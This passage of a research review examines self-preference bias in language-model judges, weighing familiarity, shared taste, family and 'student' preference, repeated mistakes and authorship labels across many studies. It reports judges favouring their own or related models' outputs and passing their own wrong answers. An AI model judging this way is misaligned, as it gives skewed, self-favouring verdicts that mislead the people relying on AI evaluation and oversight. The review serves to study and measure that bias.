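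The four judges that fit the familiarity explanation had little bias, and only two of them, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, clearly overrated their own answers. Vicuna-7b's bias was close to zero. Oasst-pythia-12b slightly underrated its own answers, even though they were more predictable to it than other models' answers and it gave too much weight to predictability. Its answers may have been weak enough to hide a small bias in its favour, but the result is not what the familiarity explanation predicts.

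Equal win rates at equal perplexity also don't rule out a bias toward the judge's own answers. Suppose that, among answers of similar perplexity, people choose the judge's own answers 40% of the time and other models' answers 50% of the time, while the judge chooses both 50% of the time. The judge then overrates its own answers by 10 percentage points relative to people. Wataoka and colleagues compared only the judge's win rates at this step, so they could have missed such a bias.

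### Comparing texts of similar perplexity

Pombal and colleagues reached a different conclusion with newer models and yes/no criteria. For each of nine open judges, they sorted the outputs of all twelve models into four equal groups by perplexity. They then pooled the nine judges and recalculated the self-preference ratio within each group. If familiarity explained the whole bias, the ratio within each group should be close to 1.

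In the group with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61) and 1.03 on HealthBench (1.01 to 1.06). Pombal and colleagues take these figures as evidence against the familiarity explanation. The ratios for the other three groups are of little use because few of the judges' own outputs fell into them. In the third group on LiveCodeBench, for example, the ratio was 17.63 (interval 0 to 44).

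Only the code result is sizeable. On HealthBench, judges were 3% more likely to pass their own failures. On IFEval, the ratio was 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03), so no self-preference remained, as we would expect if familiarity explained the small bias on that benchmark before the sorting.

Even the 1.48 may include some effect of familiarity, because a group containing a quarter of all outputs is broad. A judge's own outputs make up about a twelfth of the total, so if all of them were in the lowest quarter, they would make up a third of it and could still be the most predictable texts there. Narrower groups would reduce this problem, but each would contain fewer failures to compare.

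*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which examines judges that compare answers in different languages, also suggests that perplexity has a moderate influence at most. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. However, this bias was towards a language rather than an author.

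*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* rejects familiarity as a substantial cause of bias in its own setting, where changing only the authorship label changed the scores of identical texts. Familiarity can't explain that effect because the wording stayed the same, but a judge could still respond to familiar wording when there is no label.

### A taste that shapes both writing and judging

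Perplexity and verdicts could be strongly linked even if judges do not reward predictability, because training can shape both how a model writes and how it grades. Developers train chat models on examples and ratings of good answers. A model that has learned to open with a caveat may also give other models credit for doing so. Its own answers would then have low perplexity and receive high marks from it, both because of its learned preference for caveats.

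GPT-4's verdict on the blue items fits this description, since only its own answer opened with a caveat. Wataoka and colleagues themselves suggest that an advanced model may choose between answers of similar quality by how well each follows the policies the model has learned. This is a plausible explanation for GPT-4's bias, but it is different from a preference for familiar wording.

The two explanations also differ in how clearly the judge is at fault. Rewarding predictable wording is a mistake, because predictability doesn't in itself make an answer better. A preference for caveats, however, may reflect a defensible standard for good answers, even if most users disagree with it.

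To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to change how predictable a text is without changing the qualities the judge rewards. For example, they could train a judge on many texts in a style it normally scores low until that style becomes predictable to it. If its scores for new answers in that style rose, familiarity would be the more likely cause. The training texts would have to appear as quoted material, because otherwise the model might also learn to associate that style with good answers. Researchers could also replace common words with rarer synonyms while keeping the content and layout the same. If human readers rated the two versions equally and the judge did not, a preference for certain layouts or caveats could not explain the difference.

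Existing results mostly fit both explanations of self-preference, familiar wording and a preference for certain styles. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found that answer style and the judge's later training data both influence self-preference, but either could affect which styles the judge prefers as well as which wording is familiar to it.

A preference for long answers isn't enough to explain self-preference bias, because the bias can persist among outputs of similar length. Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by length for all twelve judges and found that the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 0.90 for the shortest quarter and 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10. The researchers suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate, which gives a judge more opportunity to overlook its own failures.

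### Judging a related model's text

A judge should find text by a model from its own family fairly familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour such text, using models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge marked its own output. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts.

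Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by comparing different judges' support for the same family, because differences in one judge's support across families can reflect the quality of the answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support and the other families' answers 46%, while the Yi judge gave its own family slightly less support than it gave the others. But other judges also preferred Qwen's answers and ranked Yi's low, so these gaps mostly reflect quality.

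| Family of the answers | Support from the related judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The Llama difference comes from unrounded figures.) Each of the four families received more support from its related judge, by an average of 6.7 points. The effect did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the answers. But the two annotators who gave those verdicts agreed on only two thirds of the items, so the control could have missed small differences in quality.

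The 6.7-point difference may understate the preference in verdicts that do not depend on order. The judges chose a different winner in 55% of pairs when the order changed, and the researchers counted these pairs as ties. Among the stable verdicts, the difference was 21 points, but this is not a corrected estimate because some judges, such as Qwen, contributed a disproportionate share of those verdicts.

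Familiarity was strongly related to the effect. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Before Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, a judge had about 35% higher odds of supporting an answer if it came from its own family, compared with about 12% higher odds afterwards. The regression coefficient for family fell by 61% but remained statistically significant.

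Awuni and colleagues warn that this does not mean 61% of the bias is due to familiarity. Adding a variable to this type of regression can change the coefficients for technical reasons. A shared taste could also make related models' answers both easier to predict and more highly rated. The researchers measured familiarity only on the first 400 characters of each answer, so the figure might differ for whole answers. They also found that a general measure of similarity in style did not predict support, but this measure does not isolate features such as lists, headings or hedging.

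These results may help explain why Roytburg and colleagues saw almost no change after removing relatives from their stand-ins. If a quarter of a judge's stand-ins are relatives and the judge favours them by 6 points, removing them would raise the measured excess by only 1.5 points, which would be easy to miss.

Stronger judges can favour models from their own family more than they favour themselves. Pombal and colleagues reported that on LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B was about 9 times as likely to pass failing code from GPT-5 as failing code from unrelated models, but only 6 times as likely to pass its own. If this bias depended on a judge recognising its own work, we would expect it to favour its own code most. Part of the difference could be because GPT-5's failures are harder to spot.

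Koyama and colleagues found similar preferences in models that judge image captions. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images and then scored all the captions. The researchers adjusted the average scores for each judge's strictness and for how well each model's captions did overall. Every model still scored its own captions higher than expected, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured captions by other LLaVA models. The researchers suspect that shared components and overlapping training data are the cause. The adjusted scores show how unusual a judge's mark is compared with other judges' marks, so a high value does not necessarily mean a large difference in points.

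### Judging a model trained on the judge's text

Familiar features can also pass from one developer's model to another's through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, making each copy a "student" of the model that wrote those answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on general requests.

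The researchers call it preference leakage when a judge favours its own student. To measure it, they take the win rate that a student receives from its own teacher and compare it with the average of the win rates that the two teachers give it:

leakage for one student = (teacher's win rate − average of both judges' win rates) / average of both judges' win rates

The leakage score for a pair of students is the mean of their two values. If GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, and Gemini picks its own student at the same rate, each student has an average win rate of 50%. The leakage score is then (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

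Averaged over two benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 24% with Mistral students and 28% with Qwen students. It was 16% and 22% for Llama and Gemini, and close to zero with both kinds of student for GPT-4o and Llama. If judges favoured students just for being theirs, GPT-4o and Llama should also have disagreed about each other's students. These two models may write in similar ways and value similar features, while Gemini's style may be more distinctive.

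Leakage was weaker when the judge and teacher were less closely related. With the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 24% when the teacher was the judge, 9% when the judge was a close relative of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 3% when the judge was a more distant one, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. But it was still about 20% when the researchers trained one Mistral model on the judge's answers, had it write new answers, and trained a fresh Mistral model on those.

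The judges showed little ability to recognise their students' writing. They were right 41% to 53% of the time when shown single texts and 30% to 52% when shown pairs. Li and colleagues describe this as about the level of guessing, although Llama's 30% in pairs is well below it. However, a small classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82% of the time. The students' texts therefore contained distinctive features, and judges could respond to these without being able to identify whose student had written the text.

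To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, format or wording. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style reduced leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing format reduced it to 9.8%, and removing wording reduced it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, removing style or format reduced it from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and removing wording hardly changed it. The Llama and Gemini results support the researchers' conclusion that wording matters little, but the GPT-4o and Gemini results do not. In both pairs, at least half of the leakage remained after each type of rewriting. Each rewrite removed only one type of feature, so the others may account for some of the remaining leakage.

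In a variant of the experiment, the students learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of existing answers instead of from answers the teachers had written. This should transmit a teacher's taste fairly directly, without its wording. Leakage was only 5%, compared with 24% for students that copied the teacher's answers. This suggests that copied text, rather than taste alone, causes the leakage, but the evidence is weak because learning from choices may simply have changed the students less.

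Li and colleagues had no human reference verdicts in their main experiment, so they can show that each judge favours its own students more than the other judge does, but not which judge is wrong. They also did not report how predictable the students' answers were to the judges. A judge might favour its students because their answers are familiar, or because the students learned a style that it rates highly.

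### Machine text and human text

If judges reward familiar wording, they should often prefer a chatbot's text to an equally good one by a person, even if the chatbot is another developer's. A shared taste among chatbots would have the same effect. The experiments by Wataoka et al., Awuni et al. and Li et al. can't confirm this preference, because they compare only texts by models. The human summaries from the 2024 recognition tests are not ideal for checking it either, because many read like headlines.

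A fair comparison would use human and machine texts that contain the same information and that human readers rate equally. The judge would have to come from a different model family than the model that wrote the machine texts. If it still preferred the machine texts, researchers could check whether the preference grew with the difference in perplexity between the human and machine versions.

### Changing the wording

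Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, directly changed the wording of answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each choice. Each model then judged its own answers against the others'. When the judge's answer was wrong and its rival's was right, the cases the researchers focused on, judges that identified an answer as their own also tended to prefer it (correlation of 0.63).

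The first change was small. Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Thirty annotators compared 500 original answers with their altered versions and found no difference in quality. After the change, the five judges recognised their answers less often and voted for their own wrong answers less often. Mahbub and Feng found the same in four further judges, with these results:

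| Judge | Correct verdicts, original wording | Correct verdicts, two synonyms | Recognition, original wording | Recognition, two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The verdicts in the table are for cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, while recognition covers all its answers.

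Replacing words with synonyms affected judges more when the altered answer was their own than when both answers came from other models. Mahbub and Feng infer that the synonyms worked mainly by making it harder for judges to recognize their own answers, not by making the answers worse.

The table only partly supports that. Mistral-Small's verdicts improved the most, by almost 7 points, although it hardly ever recognised its own answers and its recognition fell by only about 1 point. GPT-OSS's recognition fell nearly three times as much, but its verdicts improved by only 3 points. If lower recognition were the main reason for the improvement, we would expect the models whose recognition fell more to improve more.

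Familiarity could also explain why the judges reacted more to changes in their own answers. Mahbub and Feng chose synonyms partly because earlier research on detecting machine text had found that small changes raise a model's perplexity more on its own text than on other text. For example, if a 25-token answer has a perplexity of 2 and a synonym swap reduces the probability of two tokens from 0.5 to 0.01, perplexity rises to about 2.7. A judge that favours predictable wording would then score the answer lower, even if it had never recognised the answer as its own. The researchers did not report perplexities before and after the swap, so their results don't show which explanation is right. A preference for certain layouts or caveats is a less likely explanation here, because replacing two words with synonyms leaves those unchanged.

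In a further test, the researchers restyled code by two Llama models without changing what it did. The judges' verdicts on their own wrong programs became more accurate or stayed the same against all six opponents. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B's correct verdicts rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition of its own code stayed at about 14%. Self-preference again fell without a matching fall in recognition, although the percentages suggest that this comparison involved only about 22 programs.

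Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style by having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own wording. If style or familiarity were the only cause, this should have removed the judge's reason to favour its own wrong answer. Instead, both recognition and harmful self-preference increased. The researchers attribute this to judges choosing the answer they agreed with once the styles matched. The paraphrases may also have weakened some of the rivals' arguments, since the quality checks the researchers describe were for the synonym swaps, not the paraphrases.

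They also swapped the reasons to test whether judges favored their own wording or the answer they had originally chosen. Each judge saw its own wrong answer with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct answer with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges, two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose the correct answer. This suggests that their own wording could outweigh their earlier choice, but they may also have written more convincing reasons than their rivals. The two weaker judges chose their original wrong answers more often when the rival had written the reasons.

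## Repeating one's own mistake when marking

Suppose a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and a model has to find the original price. The correct answer is $100, but the model adds 20% to $80 and answers $96. Later the same model marks that answer. If it repeats the mistake when it reworks the problem, it gets $96 again and marks the answer correct. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognise the answer as its own or favour the way it is written.

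A commenter on Panickssery and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work on recognition argued that a model evaluating an answer is in effect answering the question itself and comparing the two results. Two copies of one model agree more often than two different models do, so, on this view, a judge will pass more answers when the same model wrote them. The commenter thought the same would happen with two people, or with one person on two occasions, but was unsure whether this could explain every detail of which models recognise and prefer which others.

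### A worked example

For example, a judge that got a question wrong might repeat the same wrong answer 70% of the time when it works the question again, and find the right one the other 30%. Another model that gets the question wrong might give the judge's original wrong answer 25% of the time. When marking, the judge works the question again and marks an answer correct if it matches the one it has just reached.

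It therefore passes its own wrong answer 70% of the time. It passes the other model's wrong answer only if it repeats its mistake and the other model made the same one, which happens in 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5% of cases. (If the judge sometimes made a new mistake instead of finding the right answer, more of the other model's errors could match, but the total could not exceed 40%.) With r for the rate at which the judge repeats its mistake and m for the rate at which the other model's wrong answer matches it,

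own errors passed = r

other model's errors passed = r × m

gap = r × (1 − m)

A researcher would find that this judge passes its own errors four times as often as another model's, even though its rule doesn't consider who wrote the answer. When the other model also answers $96, the judge passes that answer 70% of the time too.

The same rule produces self-preference when the judge compares two answers. Suppose one is wrong and the other correct, and the judge votes for whichever matches its own result, or tosses a coin if neither does. When the wrong answer comes from another model, the coin toss adds 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 26.25% to the 17.5%.

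| Wrong answer shown to the judge | Passed when marked alone | Preferred to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 70% | 70% |
| Another model's | 17.5% | 43.75% |
| Another model's, identical to the judge's | 70% | 70% |

Under the stand-in control, this judge would show an excess of about 26 points. The figures are invented, but they resemble Llama-3.3-70B's rates on factual questions (65% for its own losing answers and 42% for stand-ins). An excess over the stand-ins therefore need not come from favouring an author. The control accounts for how hard a question is, but not for the judge's tendency to repeat a particular mistake.

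### How often models share mistakes

The gap depends on how often other models make the same mistake as the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

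Models agreed more in their errors when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also raise the figures. If the key is wrong, two models that both choose the correct option will count as sharing an error, and accurate models will make the same correct choice more often.

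The rate varies between studies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, when several of its 15 models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If m were 0.87 in the worked example, the judge would pass 61% of the other model's errors and 70% of its own, a gap of only 9 percentage points. Widely shared mistakes therefore make a judge look less biased towards itself, but also less accurate at marking every model. They also limit the benefit of using several judges. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

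*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sampled five answers per model to each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It then paired the answers of two models and took the cases where at least one answer was wrong. In four example pairs of models, both models gave the same wrong answer in 2% to 47% of these cases. Comparing a model's repeated answers with one another in this way would give r, the other quantity in the formula.

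Shared errors also seem to occur outside multiple-choice tests, but the evidence is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. But if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two forecasters guessing at random and independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, would have errors correlated at 0.8 on events that happen half the time.

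Code can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a four-option question, so m could be very low. Pombal and colleagues found a ratio of 20 for GPT-5. For the simple matching rule to explain that ratio, unrelated models would have to make GPT-5's mistake in about 5% of their failures. GPT-5 passed GPT-oss-120B's failing code about twelve times as often as the unrelated models' failing code, so GPT-oss-120B would have to make the same mistake in about 60% of its failures. Researchers could check both figures by comparing the bugs.

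### Judging by one's own answers

Kim and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a judge's answers served as the answer key. A model then gains a point wherever it makes the same mistake as the judge, and loses one wherever it is right and the judge is wrong:

inflation = share of questions both get wrong in the same way − share only the judge gets wrong

Suppose a judge marks answers right when they match its own, and its own are wrong on 20 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 4 of those 20 and repeats the judge's wrong answer on 10, so its score is 6 points too high. A stronger model is right on 12 and repeats the judge's wrong answer on 5, so its score is 7 points too low. The judge itself would score 100, which is 20 points too high.

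The real data followed this pattern. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In some cases they most overrated models from their own developer. But Kim and colleagues matched answers that the models had already given, without asking any judge for a verdict, so their calculation shows what would happen if judges followed the matching rule, not whether they do.

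Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did collect verdicts. They used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU factual questions. Some 39 models answered each question both by choosing an option and in free text, and nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers then used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge:

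similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if the models had the same accuracies but answered independently. If both models are right 60% of the time on ten-option questions, expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.38. If observed agreement is 60%, their similarity is 0.36.

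Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy on the multiple-choice version, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

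Some of that extra credit may be deserved. Goel and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well in free text compared with their multiple-choice results. Five of the nine judges come from those two families, so controlling for multiple-choice accuracy would understate the quality of free-text answers from models related to them. Similar models may also share a style. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established a cause. Doing so would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

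*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures how often a model accepts wrong answers, which avoids the problem of deserved credit. It tested 12 fairly small models from four families. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, both within and between families. This fits the prediction that the effect extends to other authors, although solutions can be similar in wording as well as in their mistakes.

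In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models each judged every wrong answer that any of them had given to medical questions about images. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the other models', even after a regression controlled for the judge's leniency, which model wrote the answer, and how hard the question was for that judge. The judges may have repeated their mistakes, but they may also have recognized their own answers or favored familiar wording. To separate these explanations, researchers need wrong answers that match the judge's own but come from another source.

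### Stand-ins with the same wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues made that comparison in their check with stand-ins that reached the judge's wrong answer through different reasoning. If judges only compared conclusions, the excess should have been zero, as in the last row of the worked example. The results are averages over mathematics, code and factual questions.

| Judge | Excess, all stand-ins (points) | Excess, same wrong answer (points) | Standard error of the latter |
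|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 | −3.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | −5.4 | 2.8 |

Only the first three of the eleven judges had a positive excess over these stand-ins, and they also had the largest excess over all stand-ins. The other eight had little or no excess over all stand-ins to explain. A shared final answer does not fully explain the excess of the first three. Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell by 5 points, which may be because it was repeating its own answer, but could also be chance.

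The check is limited because it leaves out questions on which no other model made the judge's mistake, where matching should produce the most self-preference. Leaving them out may be why Llama-3.3-70B's excess rose, since the matching rule doesn't explain an increase. What counts as the same error is also less clear in code, because programs have no final answer to match. The figures for all stand-ins also don't always agree with the main results. Gemma-2-27B's figure is −6.8 points, while its main results for the same three datasets average +3.6.

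A broader version of the explanation could still be true, because two models can reach the same wrong answer in different ways. One might get $96 by adding 20% to $80, and another by finding $100 and then making a mistake in the last line. A judge that checks each step might accept the first solution because it makes the same error itself, but catch the mistake in the second. This check would count both as the same wrong answer.

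The swapped-reasons experiment by Mahbub and Feng also counts against simple matching, because a judge that only compared conclusions would have kept its original choice regardless of who wrote the explanation. Their paraphrasing experiment points toward simple matching, and they infer that completely eliminating self-preference would require separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct.

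### Answer keys and other predictions

If the bias comes from judges repeating their own mistakes, it should disappear when they have an answer key, because they don't need to work the problem again. Goel and colleagues gave five judges the answer options with the correct one marked, but they used the majority verdict as a standard for assessing judges without a key, not to test whether the preference for similar models disappeared. Even if it did disappear, this would be weak support for the explanation, because a key also limits how much recognition or style can affect the verdict. A bias that persisted with a key would be more informative, since repeated mistakes could not explain it.

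The role of r is also untested. Judges should favour their own wrong answers most on questions where they reliably repeat the mistake, and hardly at all on questions they usually get right on a second attempt. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had each model answer once, always taking the most probable next token, so their data can't be used to estimate how often a model would repeat a mistake.

Measuring r would also help explain why larger models often favour their own errors more. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. That similarity should raise m and so reduce self-preference, which means r can explain the pattern only if it rises enough to outweigh the increase in m. For example, if r rose from 0.5 to 0.9 while m rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the gap would grow from 37.5 to 45 points.

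The judges in Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' main experiment had to give their verdicts immediately, without writing out a solution. A model might still arrive at an option for a factual question this way, but it seems less likely to be able to rework a long mathematics problem. This may be why the excess over stand-ins was more common on factual questions than in mathematics, although the mathematics results rest on fewer errors by the strongest judges.

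Repeated mistakes explain self-preference less naturally on open-ended requests, which may have no right answer. Qwen2.5-32B had an excess of 12 points on such requests. The commenter's own example was a subjective question, so a model might repeat an opinion the way it repeats a calculation. But that would be hard to distinguish from a taste that shapes both the model's writing and its judging.

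## Telling the judge who wrote the text

A judge's own text usually differs from competing text in wording, taste and mistakes, as well as authorship, and any of these differences could produce a preference. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the stated author while keeping the text the same. A difference in score between two labels then can't come from familiar wording or mistakes the judge shares.

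Researchers can also use false labels, attributing the judge's own text to another model or another model's text to the judge, to test whether the verdict depends on the text or the label.

### Swapping the names on two summaries

Panickssery and colleagues tried this in 2024 with their news summaries. They added a bracketed note after each summary in a pair to name its source, and ran the comparison once with the correct names and once with the names swapped. The scores below are the judge's average preference for the summary it actually wrote.

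| Judge and dataset | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both preferred the summary labeled as their own, although GPT-3.5 did so only slightly when the prompt swapped the labels. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels made little difference. GPT-4 preferred its own summary almost as strongly when the prompt attributed it to someone else, so its choice depended more on the text than on the label.

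Oddly, adding names raised Llama 2's preference for its own summaries from about even to 0.82 and 0.97, whether the names were right or wrong. If Llama 2 had responded to the names, its scores in the last two columns would differ, so the rise must have another cause, perhaps a quirk of the prompt.

Panickssery and colleagues offer the XSUM reversal as further evidence that recognising a text leads a judge to favour it. But the labels were source names, so GPT-4 may have favoured the name "GPT-4" because of its reputation. The published scores average over all the rival sources, including human writers, so they can't show which explanation is right.

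### Story ideas in someone else's words

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids this problem by naming no model, and it also removes the judge's own wording from the material. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each received the same list of 200 story constraints, ready-made sentences that each describe an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for writing a single story and repeated this 30 times, giving 300 selections in total. Nobody wrote the stories, so the judges saw only the 20 sentences, whose wording was the same whichever model had picked them.

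The models' selections still had recognisable patterns. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

In the unlabelled experiment, every model scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities: originality, coherence, how much the elements depend on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. At the other extreme, Qwen3.6-35B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than other models'.

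The researchers separated favouritism from quality with a regression:

score = baseline + self-preference (if the selection is the judge's own) + judge's severity + quality of the model that selected + effect of the particular selection

With all ten judges, the self-preference term was +0.18 points. The researchers then dropped Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every quality. Without those two, the term fell to +0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

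Judges like these can distort the result without favouring anyone. Suppose a judge gives every selection a 6, and the other judges rate its own selections as weak. The regression predicts a lower score for weak selections, so it counts the judge's 6 for its own selections as self-preference, even though the judge also gives a 6 to everyone else's weak selections.

The result of +0.003 is an average, however, and individual judges may still have favoured or disfavoured their own selections. The researchers ran a second version of the regression, with all ten judges, and let the effect differ from judge to judge. The average was no longer reliably above zero, but the judges' effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 points, about as large as the label effect the researchers found next.

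### Crossing the label with the real author

For the labelled experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored about equally when unlabelled. The average scores in each pair had to be within 0.25 points of each other, and the scores on each quality within 1 point. This gave 40 pairs per judge. The judge then scored each selection separately, once with a prompt calling it "your own selection" and once with a prompt attributing it to "another language model". It repeated each rating three times.

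| Who really made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

With true labels alone, the researchers would have had only the 4.92 and 4.48 scores, and the gap could have come from either the label or the selections. The false labels provided scores for the other two combinations of author and label. Changing the label moved the score by about 0.43 points regardless of who made the selection, while changing the real author under the same label moved it by at most 0.02. The label effect was largest for how much the elements depend on one another (0.57) and for originality (0.53), and smallest for coherence (0.29).

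A gap between the two labels could arise because judges raised scores for work they took for their own, lowered scores for the rest, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers compared each labelled score with the judge's earlier unlabelled score. Averaged over the ten judges, "your own selection" raised scores by about 0.15 points and "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28, so roughly two thirds of the gap was a penalty on work attributed to others.

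Six of the ten judges raised their scores when the text was labelled as their own and lowered them when it was labelled as the work of "another language model". Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, added 0.30 points under the self-label and took off 0.34 under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for text labelled as their own. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for text labelled as another model's, by 0.34 points. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more under "another language model".

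Both movements would occur if the judge scored unlabelled work between its own work and other models' work because the prompt did not identify the author. GPT-5.5 would then treat unlabelled work much as it treats its own, and Claude Opus 4.7 would treat it as someone else's. But the labelled prompts also stated that the selector had chosen the constraints as the most useful for a single story, and the unlabelled prompt did not. That detail could have shifted all the labelled scores up or down. Such a shift would not affect the 0.43 gap between the two labels, but it makes it less certain how much of the gap comes from raising scores and how much from lowering them.

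The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, which are closer to what judges normally read. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in the same style. On ten-point scales, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no reliable effect on expected effectiveness. As a share of the scale, the effect on the overall score was less than a third as large as for story selections.

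The drop in feasibility scores is not what we would expect if the judge simply scored its own work higher. It may be a side effect of the higher novelty scores, since a judge that rates a proposal as more novel may also rate it as harder to carry out. Both experiments used tasks without a right answer, so it is unclear whether a label would change a judge's verdict on an arithmetic problem or a factual question.

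### Changing who the judge is

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, relabelled the judge rather than the work. They ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight models. Most used a word-pairing task adapted from psychology. The model received 16 words, eight pleasant (such as "love" and "success") and eight unpleasant (such as "war" and "failure"), and had to write one of two names after each, for example "GPT" or "Gemini". The more a reply paired the model's own name with pleasant words and the rival's name with unpleasant ones, the more self-preference it showed. Even-handed replies would average 50%.

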